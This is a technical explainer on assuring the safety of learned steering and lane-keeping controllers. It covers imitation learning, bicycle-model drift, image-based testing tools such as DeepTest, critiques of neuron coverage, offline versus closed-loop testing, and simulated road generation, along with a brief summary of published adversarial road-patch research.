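# Safety assurance of neural-network steering and lane-keeping controllers in vehicles and robots

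## Learned steering controllers and what assuring them means

A learned steering controller is a neural network that turns camera images, or measurements of a vehicle's position and motion, into steering commands. Engineers use recorded driving or simulation to adjust the network's numerical weights until its commands are good enough, rather than writing the steering rule themselves. A lane-keeping system consists of this network, the vehicle, and the sensors and other software that keep the vehicle in its lane. Safety assurance means producing evidence that the system will keep the vehicle in its lane and cause no harm under stated conditions, and determining how strongly the evidence supports that claim.

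The technique dates from 1989, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that steered a car on public roads. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) presented ALVINN's best-known successor, NVIDIA's DAVE-2. Researchers who test or verify steering networks still study DAVE-2.

### One control cycle

A camera behind the windscreen takes an image. Software crops and normalises it, the network computes a steering command from it, and a motor turns the front wheels to match. The camera takes the next image from the car's new position. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 repeats this cycle 30 times a second, so a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) covers about 0.8 m between images. Its steering command is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. NVIDIA chose 1/r over r because the radius of a straight line is infinite, while 1/r passes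 smoothly through zero between a left turn and a right turn.

Researchers can study the network with this loop open or closed. Offline testing compares the network's outputs with expected values on recorded or altered images. Closed-loop testing lets the network drive, in simulation or physically, so that each command changes the next image. NVIDIA's simulator closes the loop with recorded video. It sends the network a frame, feeds the resulting command to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and calculates the car's new position. It then warps the next recorded frame to match the view from that position, and repeats. When the simulated car strays more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts this as a human intervention and puts the car back.

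### Three designs

DAVE-2 is an end-to-end network that turns pixels into a steering command with no hand-designed step between. It has nine layers. The first normalises the image and stays fixed during training. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image to pick out local patterns. Three use 5×5 grids that move two pixels at a time, and two use 3×3 grids that move one pixel at a time. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to the single number 1/r. The network has about 250,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

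NVIDIA's group had collected about 72 hours of driving by March 2016, mostly in New Jersey, with the driver's steering recorded alongside the video. They kept only stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten frames a second, and added extra weight to curves because most driving is straight. Training then adjusted the weights to minimise the mean squared error,

loss = (1/N) × Σ (network's 1/r − target 1/r)²,

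over the N training images. Training a network to copy human steering in this way is behavioural cloning. On a typical drive in New Jersey the car steered itself about 98% of the time. If each takeover cost the six seconds that the group assumed in its simulations, that means one takeover every five minutes. The successor, PilotNet, averaged about 500 km of highway between takeovers by 2020, according to Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*. PilotNet outputs a path, and a separate control system steers along it.

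A more traditional design puts a lane detector in front of a conventional controller. A network estimates where the lane boundaries are, and a short hand-written formula converts the car's offset into a wheel angle. Engineers can then check the intermediate quantity, lane position, on its own, but it is hard to define. After his company had tried to label lane lines, comma.ai's founder geohot (2023) complained in *Imitation Learning* that they have no clear definition, unlike steering angle, which a simple sensor measures. Larger systems split the task further into modules for perception, prediction, planning and control.

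A controller can also be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy (a rule that maps observations to actions) learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues describe open driving agents in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that learned entirely from synthetic traffic by driving among other learning agents, with no human examples. Such a policy practises recovering from its own mistakes. But its designers have to include everything they care about in the reward, and errors in the simulator can affect how the policy drives on the road.

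### From wheel angle to lateral error

All of these designs end in a wheel angle, and the standard way to work out what a wheel angle does to a car is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that the tyres never slip sideways. *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) gives the equations in their simplest form:

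dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = (v/L) tan δ

Here x and y are the coordinates of the rear wheel, θ is the heading, v the speed, L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and δ the angle of the front wheel. On a straight road along the x axis, y is the lateral error, the distance between the vehicle's centre and the centre of its lane.

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide starts in the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, which leaves a margin of 0.9 m on each side. It travels at 25 m/s, has a wheelbase of 2.7 m, and its front wheels point 0.1 degrees (0.00175 radians) away from where they should. For small angles the equations reduce to

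y ≈ v² δ t² / (2L) = 625 × 0.00175 × t² / 5.4 ≈ 0.20 t².

Setting y to 0.9 m gives t ≈ 2.1 seconds. The car has by then covered 53 m and turned by only 2 degrees.

An error of that size is ordinary. Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, instrumented a 2011 Nissan Leaf and had to subtract a constant offset of 2.7 degrees at the steering wheel for straight driving to come out as straight. The car's steering ratio is 17.3, so the offset equals 0.16 degrees at the road wheels.

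The kinematic model ignores tyre slip. Most cars understeer, turning less than the geometry predicts, and the difference grows with speed. With the Leaf's measured mass and tyre stiffness, the usual formula for steady cornering gives about 3.3 seconds instead of 2.1. The kinematic model therefore overestimates how fast the car drifts, though an understeering car also responds more weakly to corrections.

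How far to trust the model depends on what it is used for. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) treats it as valid while sideways acceleration stays below half the friction limit, or roughly 4.9 m/s² on dry asphalt. Aertssen and colleagues drove circles at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², inside that limit, and found that the model's five-second predictions were off sideways by 1.2 m on average. An error that large may be acceptable for planning a route round a bend, but it exceeds the whole margin in the example.

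### How feedback corrects an error

Two seconds is more than 60 control cycles, which is plenty of time to correct a drift if the controller reacts to it. A conventional controller might use the rule

δ = −k₁ y − k₂ θ,

with k₁ set to 0.5 degrees of wheel angle per metre of lateral error and k₂ to 0.3 degrees per degree of heading error. The same constant error of 0.1 degrees now pushes the car sideways only until the correction cancels it, which happens where 0.5 × y = 0.1, at y = 0.2 m. In the kinematic model the car settles there in about four seconds and stays. The heading term matters as well: without it the simulated car would weave from side to side indefinitely.

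The designer of an end-to-end network does not set k₁. The network corrects a drift only if an image taken slightly right of centre yields a command slightly further to the left, and whether it does depends on the training images. The training loss is a poor measure of this behaviour. In DAVE-2's units, a constant 0.1-degree wheel error is an error of 0.00065 in 1/r, which adds about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to the mean squared error. Jitter of the same size that alternates between left and right adds the same amount to the loss but barely moves the car.

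comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance devices, met the problem early. Its first cloned steering model drove for perhaps ten seconds and then drifted to one side of the lane, geohot recalled. The remedy was to add k₁ back by hand. A lane model estimated the positions of the left and right lines, and the software subtracted a multiple of their average from the steering network's output.

### Compounding error

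Attentive drivers rarely let a car get half a metre off centre and pointing at the verge, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of recovering from that position. A network trained to imitate this driving is outside its training data when it drifts there. Its next command is likely to be worse, which takes it further from that data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The first error falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the policy never recovers and errs at all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Multiplying these two quantities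 and summing over all t gives a total that grows with T². With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, about half a minute of DAVE-2's driving, the policy would average 48 mistakes in the worst case, compared with 0.1 if it recovered at once from each mistake.

That analysis counts each action as right or wrong, which suits discrete choices better than steering angles. The worst case is worse for continuous actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some control problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps out disturbances. They built those problems to be hard, so the proof does not predict that a given car will fail this way, but it does show that a small training error does not guarantee a small driving error in general.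 A car's lateral position also lacks the self-damping that those systems have, as the bicycle example showed.

More of the same data does not help much. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a video game from a human player's laps, on a track with no barriers. Adding laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike. They then tried a procedure called DAgger, for dataset aggregation:

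1. Let the current policy drive and record the situations it gets into.
2. Have the expert supply the correct steering for each of them.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

NVIDIA's group avoided letting a half-trained network drive a real car by creating the missing situations artificially. They used cameras to the left and right of the main one for off-centre views, and warped images to produce further shifts and rotations. The target for each altered image was the command that would bring the car back to the right position and heading in two seconds. The altered images also have to cover the right kinds of deviation. An early version, tried on a small wheeled robot, wandered off a path after a few tens of metres. Bojarski and colleagues suspected that it had learned to recover from shifts but not from rotations,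 so they added rotated images, and the robot stayed on the path. Theory supports this approach. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works, with errors compounding only to a limited extent, if the expert's own driving stabilises the system and the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

To assure conventional safety-critical software, engineers trace each written requirement to the code that implements it, review that code, and run tests until every branch has executed. This process fails in two places for a steering network.

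A learned steering controller has no written specification. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest, consider it infeasible to write one by hand because it would have to spell out the logic of a human driver. The recorded human command is only one acceptable answer for an image, since another driver would have steered a little differently. NVIDIA's two-second rule for off-centre images is a design choice, and three seconds might have worked as well. Averaging acceptable answers can even produce an unacceptable one. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that at a fork in the road, a network trained to minimise average error can choose a path between the lanes.

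Reading the code does not reveal the behaviour either. DAVE-2's program is a short list of layers, and the same program with different weights could steer off the road. A single image executes nearly every line, so one test gives nearly complete statement coverage without showing whether the steering is safe. Engineers can inspect the weights, but nobody can read a steering rule from them. NVIDIA's group could not even say which layers detect the road and which do the steering.

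Engineers can still test the conventional code around the network with ordinary methods. comma.ai, for example, applies mutation testing to the safety checks in its vehicle-interface code, planting small faults to see whether the tests catch them. The safety checks compare numbers with thresholds, so the correct result is known. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, a new tool cut the time for mutation testing from 45 minutes to 30 seconds.

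Engineers can write requirements for the learned part at the level of the whole lane-keeping system over time, such as keeping the lateral error below 0.9 m. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argues for this level because safety depends on how components interact, and a component that meets its own specification can still contribute to a crash. Such a requirement needs an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work.

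That boundary is hard to draw because a controller can be affected by conditions that few engineers would think to list, such as the banners around a track, as well as by obvious ones like sunshine. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, NVIDIA's team tuned PilotNet on the demonstration course during rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes after the organisers changed the fencing and banners. Retraining on the spot fixed both problems.

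### Four kinds of assurance

Testing means running the network or the whole system on chosen inputs and applying a test oracle, a rule for judging whether each test passed. It supports the claim that the system behaved acceptably in the cases tried. If those cases are a fair sample of the operational design domain, the results also give an estimate of the system's failure rate.

Formal verification replaces sampled tests with a mathematical proof that covers every starting state in a stated set. For a controller, the proof usually concerns the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into from given starting states within a given time. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains how to compute a larger set that is certain to contain the reachable set. Because each output influences the next input, the overestimate accumulates from step to step, and the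 paper lists realistic camera input among the open problems. A successful proof supports the claim that no starting state in the set leads to a violation, as long as the mathematical model matches the real car and its sensors.

A runtime monitor watches the running system and warns or intervenes when the system looks unsafe. It supports the claim that the system will detect particular kinds of trouble in time to act. In the steering example above, detecting the trouble and steering back must together take no more than two or three seconds.

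A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It supports that claim to the extent that each step of the argument holds and the evidence from tests, proofs and monitors fits the step it is meant to support.

### Where learned steering is in use

In 2026, people can buy a learned steering system, fit it to their own cars and use it on public roads. comma.ai's openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software, and its driving models have steered without reference to lane lines since 2021. The policy in version 0.11 learned to drive inside a world model, a large network that generates the video a car would record if it moved in a given way. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The policy drives in the generated video while the training software disturbs its steering and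 adds delays, and the world model supplies the action to imitate from wherever the policy ends up. This is close to DAgger, with a network as the expert. The US road-safety regulator is investigating openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

Research has moved from models that output a single steering angle to open models that plan a whole path. NVIDIA has released the weights of its Alpamayo 1 model, but not the training recipe or the 80,000 hours of driving data behind it. In November 2026 the research group KE:SAI released a camera-only policy with its code, training recipe and weights. The policy has 68 million parameters, roughly 270 times as many as DAVE-2. It learned from about 1,800 hours of public data in under a day on one eight-GPU machine. In the closed-loop driving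 simulator AlpaSim, it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. It still imitates human driving, and its designers had to train it in stages to stop it from holding its current speed when the car ahead slowed down.

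## Testing the network on altered camera images

Recorded driving video is inexpensive test material for a steering network, but most of it shows ordinary driving in good weather. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) found only sunny scenes in the test video from the Udacity challenge, a 2016 competition to predict a driver's steering from camera images. Testers who want fog or rain therefore alter the recorded images, check how the network's steering angle changes, and then have to decide which changes are errors.

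### The oracle problem

The driver's steering angle was recorded for the original image, not the altered one, and even for the original it was only one of several acceptable answers. Software testers call this lack of a definite correct answer the oracle problem, and they usually get around it in one of two ways.

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs. Fog does not move the road, so the network's angle for a foggy copy of an image should equal its angle for the original. Strict equality would flag many harmless differences. Tian and colleagues therefore used a looser relation in DeepTest:

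(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE_orig

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's angle for original image i, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered copy, MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a tolerance the tester picks. The formula compares the network's angle for the altered image with the human's angle, not with the network's angle for the original image. It also allows a less accurate network larger errors, because its MSE_orig is larger.

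The tolerance is wide in any case. The Udacity angles run from −1 to 1, which Tian and colleagues take to mean 25 degrees either way. They list a mean squared error of 0.06 for the Chauffeur network, so λ = 5 would allow errors of up to 13.7 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues list almost the same number, 0.058, as Chauffeur's root mean squared error. If that is correct, the limit would be 3.2 degrees. Even a constant 3.2-degree error at the front wheels would take the car in the earlier bicycle-model example out of its lane in about 1.1 seconds at 30 km/h.

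Differential testing does not need a recorded steering angle. The tester gives the same image to several networks that do the same job and looks for disagreement, which probably means at least one of them is wrong. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied this idea to neural networks, using a search that alters images until the networks disagree. The method misses any error that all the networks share, which is a real possibility if they learned from the same recordings. Two networks can also disagree harmlessly, for instance if one takes a bend slightly tighter. Researchers still build on both approaches, and the industry review *From Research to Practice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for autonomous systems that combines them.

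### DeepTest step by step

DeepTest works as follows:

1. Take images from the Udacity video and alter them. Simple alterations change the brightness or contrast, blur the image, or shift, scale, shear or rotate it. Photoshop filters add fog and rain.
2. Run the network on each altered image and record which neurons (the network's individual computing units) become active. A neuron counts as active if its output, scaled against the rest of its layer, exceeds 0.2.
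3. Calculate neuron coverage, which is the number of neurons that at least one test image has activated, divided by the total number of neurons.
4. Search for combinations that raise coverage. Apply two random alterations at random strengths. If the result activates new neurons, keep it, alter it further, and give those two alterations priority. Give up on an image after a set number of failures.
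5. Check every altered image against the relation above and report the violations.

Tian and colleagues ran this on three Udacity entrants. Epoch is a single convolutional network. Rambo merges the outputs of three such networks and works from the differences between consecutive images. Chauffeur adds a recurrent part that uses information from the previous 100 images. Starting from 100 images, the search raised coverage from 25% to 51% in Epoch and from 46% to 88% in Chauffeur's convolutional part.

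With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors:

| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple alteration | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations found by the search | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 |

Almost two thirds of the total comes from Rambo in fog. That result does not depend much on the tolerance, λ. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduces the count for simple alterations from 23,391 to 3, but the count for fog only falls from 9,018 to 2,801. Tian and colleagues also checked the reported errors by eye and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms, though they describe this check as subjective.

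They then added two thirds of the foggy and rainy images to Epoch's training data. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on the remaining foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on the remaining rainy ones. The split was random, so the training set probably contained nearly identical frames from the same video for many of the remaining images. The improvement could be smaller on a different road.

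### Alterations that change the correct angle

Shifting or rotating an image changes where the road appears, so the correct steering command may change too. For this reason, NVIDIA's group gave its altered training images new steering targets. DeepTest assumes that small shifts and rotations don't change the correct steering angle, but it uses shifts of up to 100 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees.

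Tian and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a simple alteration at a given strength only if the network's mean squared error on the altered images stayed within a margin ε of its error on the originals (ε was 0.03 for the results above). This filter removes large rotations, as they intended, but it would also remove a mild brightness change that misled the network on most images. Such a failure is the most serious fault the test could find. A relation that predicts how the steering command should change would avoid this problem. For example, if the altered image shows the car further to the right, the command should move to the left.

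Altered images can also be unrealistic, since a Photoshop filter only roughly imitates rain. *DeepRoad* (2018) used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. It used YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain to redraw ordinary driving scenes in that weather, and found thousands of inconsistent steering outputs in three Udacity networks. But the generator redraws the whole scene, and if it moves a lane line, the original steering angle no longer applies and the reported error may be false.

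Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, wanted altered images to vary widely but still show what the original showed. They proved that generators which map all kinds of images into one shared space must sacrifice one of these aims on realistic data. Their tool, DeepWalk, instead learns a separate low-dimensional space, or manifold, for each kind of image. It places an image on its manifold, moves it a chosen distance in a chosen direction, and converts the new point back into an image. DeepWalk did better than earlier tools, including DeepTest, in 92 of 95 comparisons, though these also covered tasks such as translation and audio classification. Its notion of validity suits classification better than steering, because an altered image can still be a valid picture of a road but show a sharper bend, which requires a different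 steering angle.

### Does neuron coverage measure anything useful?

The argument for neuron coverage is that a neuron no test activates might hide a bug, just as a line of ordinary code no test executes might. *DeepXplore* introduced the measure and found it far more informative than code coverage. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three networks, which left room for further tests to increase coverage.

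Tian and colleagues measured the correlation between an image's neuron coverage and the network's steering angle, which was 0.78 for Epoch, −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. They took these values as support for a link because all three were statistically significant. But with thousands of images, even a trivial correlation is significant, and one with a magnitude near 0.1 means that coverage carries almost no information about the angle. Rambo produced most of the errors even though the 100 starting images had already activated 97% of the neurons in its largest subnetwork, leaving few for the search to activate.

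Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a handful of training images can reach 100% coverage. They propose stricter criteria modelled on a rule for aviation software, which requires tests to show that each condition affects a decision on its own. One of these criteria requires a pair of inputs between which one neuron switches on or off, the others in its layer stay the same, and a neuron in the next layer switches as a result. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the faults found by high-coverage tests to the adversarial search that produced the inputs, not to the coverage itself, an objection that stricter criteria do not answer.

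The most damaging result for neuron coverage comes from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test sets to increase coverage and found that they exposed fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. Yan and colleagues had also questioned whether the existing criteria were useful. Yang, Shi and colleagues revisited that work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

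In a study from the US standards institute NIST, Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) applied realistic transformations to a driving network's input images and examined the effect on both its neuron coverage and its output. On its page *Autonomous Systems*, updated in June 2026, NIST calls the assurance of systems with neural networks an unsolved problem and considers it "far from clear" that neuron coverage has much to do with safety. Researchers continue to refine neuron coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), for example, distinguishes coverage of a neuron's main operating range from coverage of its extremes.

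NIST recommends measuring the inputs instead. Testers list the relevant factors, such as lighting, weather and road markings, and count how many combinations of two, three or more factor values their tests include. NIST's research suggests that nearly all failures involve six factors or fewer. It gives the example of a fatal crash that involved four: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Unlike neuron coverage, this measure has a clear meaning for a driving engineer. However, it depends on testers listing the right factors, which is as hard as it is when defining an operational design domain.

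### Worst-case images

Weather tests look for errors in conditions that arise by themselves. An adversarial search looks for the most harmful input within set limits, such as a pattern that could lie on the road surface. (Proving that no image within such limits can mislead the network is a task for formal verification.)

Sato, Shen and colleagues studied such patterns on openpilot in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020). At the time, openpilot used a network to detect lane lines and a conventional controller to steer between them. The pattern looks like a dirty road repair and leaves the real lane lines visible, but the network detects a lane that bends to one side, and the controller follows the bend. Sato and colleagues found the patterns by optimisation, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

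They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane in less than 2.5 seconds, a typical driver's reaction time. On a highway this meant a deviation of 0.735 m. They tested the patterns in four ways, none of which put a full-size patch in front of a moving car:

- In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, with the patch added digitally, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, in 0.9 seconds or less on average.
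- On a printed road at 1:12 scale, the real openpilot camera device called for 24.5 degrees of steering to the left, against 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions.
- In a driving simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions.
- In a real Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h, they fed the false lane readings directly into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs, and in none of ten runs without the attack. The automatic emergency brake never triggered.

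Together the tests cover every step from patch to collision, but no single test covers the whole sequence. Five simple defences that process the image before it reaches the network, such as compression or blurring, failed to stop 99% to 100% of attacks at settings that left normal driving intact. The figures come from openpilot's older, lane-line design and do not show how the current one would respond.

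The same experiments show that a single misread image has little effect, because openpilot limits how fast the steering can turn. At 72 km/h, one completely misread frame could move the car by at most 0.3 mm before the next arrived. A successful patch has to keep misleading the network as the car moves and the view changes, so Sato and colleagues simulated the car's motion during the optimisation. The resulting 12 m patches succeeded in 66% of cases, while patches of the same length optimised on single frames, with random shifts and changes of angle, never succeeded.

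### From image errors to lane departures

An average error over test images, like the training loss, does not distinguish a steady pull to one side from harmless jitter. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) concludes that testing the network alone is ineffective for vehicles in service, because nobody can trace in advance how individual errors lead to a failure. This is the main objection to what DeepTest and its successors measure.

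Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and closed-loop tests of Chauffeur and two other Udacity entrants, Autumn and Komanda, using 90 scenarios built in the driving simulator PreScan. The scenarios had 32 attributes, such as road type, weather and speed, and together covered every possible pair of attribute values. For the offline test, the simulator generated a sequence of images for each scenario and computed the correct steering angles from the road's path. A network passed if its average absolute error stayed below 2.5 degrees. For the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car itself and passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane centre.

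| Network | Closed-loop failures (of 90) | Failures that offline testing also flagged | Scenarios where the verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 76 | 23 | 60.0% |

Offline testing detected only 74 of the 224 failures. In two other cases the network failed offline but drove safely, though the car would probably have strayed further on a longer road. In one scenario the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m off centre.

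The 2.5-degree limit is questionable. Ul Haq and colleagues calculated it as the steering error that moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, which is correct if the car's heading is off by 2.5 degrees. If its front wheels are off by 2.5 degrees, the bicycle model with a 2.7 m wheelbase gives a sideways shift of about four metres, and an error of 0.6 degrees is enough for one metre. A stricter limit would have caught more failures, but a limit of 0.6 degrees would have failed all three networks on ordinary sunny driving, because their average errors on Udacity's real test video were already between 0.85 and 1.4 degrees.

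Ul Haq and colleagues also tried to learn rules for when offline testing is good enough, such as "on straight roads with pavement". They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation, but no rule predicting that offline and closed-loop results would agree was right more than 71% of the time. They concluded that offline results could not reduce the amount of closed-loop testing needed.

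Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They objected that the original design took its correct steering angles from an autopilot that followed its own path, so the angles did not fit the images a drifting network would see. They also objected that averaging over a whole scenario could hide a few seconds of bad steering among many seconds of good steering.

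The researchers trained versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small radio-controlled car, the Donkey Car, around an 11-metre track, and did the same in a simulated copy. To cause failures, they corrupted the camera images with effects such as noise, blur and fog. They then calculated the offline error over only the 63 images from the three seconds before the car left the track. For each image, they took the correct steering angle from the most similar-looking image in the training data. Each network had 18 failing cases and 18 normal ones.

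In simulation, offline and closed-loop testing now agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur (81% according to the paper's table, which shows two missed failures that the text omits). When Stocco and colleagues returned to averaging over whole laps in simulation, offline testing missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. Most of the disagreements on the physical car were false alarms, and the oracle problem caused those they examined. In one, the network began a left turn a few frames before the human driver had, which counted as a large error although the car drove safely.

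Stocco and colleagues showed that large image errors usually precede a departure from the track, at least when corrupted images cause it. Ul Haq and colleagues found that a tester mostly could not have predicted the departure from the images alone. Stocco and colleagues had to let the car drive until it failed before they could pick out the right three seconds. Their method can therefore help explain a failure, but it cannot replace the closed-loop test needed to find one.

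## Generating roads and scenarios in simulation

A driving simulator can build a road from a short list of numbers, so it can generate a practically unlimited number of closed-loop tests. But simulation time is limited, each drive takes half a minute to several minutes, and a competent controller stays in its lane on most roads. Search-based test generation therefore uses the outcome of each drive to choose the next road, so that more runs use roads where the car comes close to failing.

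### The search loop

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, ran their searches in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics, on flat two-lane roads in clear weather. With their way of encoding and scoring roads, a basic search works like this:

1. Encode a road as ten control points. The first is fixed, and each of the others lies 25 m from the one before it, in a random direction.
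2. Draw a smooth curve through the points to get the centre line. Reject the road if it crosses itself, leaves a fixed square or ends where it started.
3. Let the controller drive the road, and record the distance d between the car's centre and the centre of its lane.
4. Score the run as fitness = min(w/2 − d), where w is the lane width and the minimum is over the whole drive. A lower score means the car came closer to leaving.
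5. Take a low-scoring road, move one of its control points by 1 to 6 m, check that the road is still valid, and go back to step 3.

The search literature calls step 5 mutation. It alters the road, whereas mutation testing plants a fault in the system under test.

In a lane 3.6 m wide, suppose the car's largest lateral errors on the first three roads are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 m. Each road's score is half the lane width minus this error, which gives 1.3, 1.0 and 0.6. The search alters the third road because it has the lowest score. It moves a control point in the middle of a straight 50 m stretch 4 m sideways. The circle through that point and its two neighbours has a radius of (25² + 4²)/(2 × 4) ≈ 80 m, which is a gentle bend. The car now strays by 1.5 m and the score falls to 0.3, so the new road replaces the third road. Moving the point another 4 m in the same direction tightens the bend to a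 radius of about 43 m. The car then strays by 1.9 m, and the score of −0.1 counts as a failure because it is negative.

The score reaches zero only when the car's centre is over the lane line. A car 1.8 m wide is then half outside its lane, so this is a looser standard than keeping the lateral error below 0.9 m.

Roads can also be encoded as curvature values instead of control points. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes a generator called WOGAN that used five such values, each setting how sharply the next stretch of road turns. This gives the search direct control over the bends, but a road can still cross itself, so the generator draws new values until it gets a valid road.

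### Failures, boundaries and maps

The simplest searches look only for failures. Riccio and Tonella describe this group, which includes AsFault, an early tool for lane-keeping systems, as trying to maximise the number of failures. This goal has two drawbacks. A bend that no car could take at the set speed counts as much as a real weakness in the network. Also, once the search has found one failure, small changes to the same road will produce many similar ones.

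Riccio and Tonella's own tool, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of nearly identical roads, one that the car completes and one on which it leaves the lane. Together the pairs trace the boundary of what the controller can handle, and an engineer can then judge whether the roads just beyond it are ones the car might ever meet. The search starts from 12 roads that the car completes, makes two copies of each and alters one copy. It then works towards two goals:

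- Get the pair to straddle the boundary. The search minimises the product of the two roads' fitness values, and any product that isn't positive counts as −1. A pair scoring 0.6 and 0.3 has a product of 0.18. If the next alteration takes the second road to −0.1, the pair has crossed.
- Keep the pairs spread out. The search maximises the distance to the nearest pair already in the archive, minus a small multiple of the distance between the pair's own two roads.

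If a new pair lies close to an archived one, the archive keeps only the pair whose two roads are more similar to each other.

Riccio and Tonella tried this on two versions of DAVE-2. They describe the network as having three convolutional and five fully connected layers, the reverse of NVIDIA's design. Both versions learned to imitate the simulator's autopilot at up to 15 mph (24 km/h). The weaker version was trained on a single wavy road and the better one on 30 varied roads. To decide which failures mattered, Riccio and Tonella used the US highway guideline for that speed, a minimum curve radius of 47 feet (14.3 m).

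| Network | Failing roads at the boundary | Roads that met the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 30 roads | 142 | 1 |
| Trained on one road | 229 | 56 |

The single valid road for the better network met the guideline by 11 cm. DeepJanus therefore exposed a real training fault, too little variety in the data, in a form that people could see. When shown one boundary road from each network, pairs of crowd workers agreed in 79 of 100 cases that the weaker network's road looked easier to drive. The boundary roads' average distance from a straight road was a less reliable measure. For the failing roads, it was 57.2 for the better network and 55.6 for the weaker one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The guideline check is also limited to curvature.

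*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) looks for the kinds of road on which failures occur. The paper had people label 440 random roads, then chose three features: how sharp the tightest bend is, how many turns the road has, and how many compass directions it covers. It added two measures of the driving, the variation in steering angle and the car's average distance from the lane centre. Any two of these five form the axes of a grid. The search picks a filled cell at random, alters its road, runs the new road in simulation, and finds the cell it belongs in. It puts the new road there if the cell is empty or holds a road with a worse score. Because the search ignores scores when picking a cell, it keeps spreading across the grid instead of concentrating on one productive area.

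In ten-hour runs, DeepHyperion found an average of 140 to 213 failures, depending on the grid's axes, compared with 5.2 for DeepJanus. Part of the gap arises because DeepJanus discards pairs that resemble those it already has. The number of cells with at least one failure is a fairer measure. DeepHyperion's best grid had 53 such cells, compared with 5 for DeepJanus.

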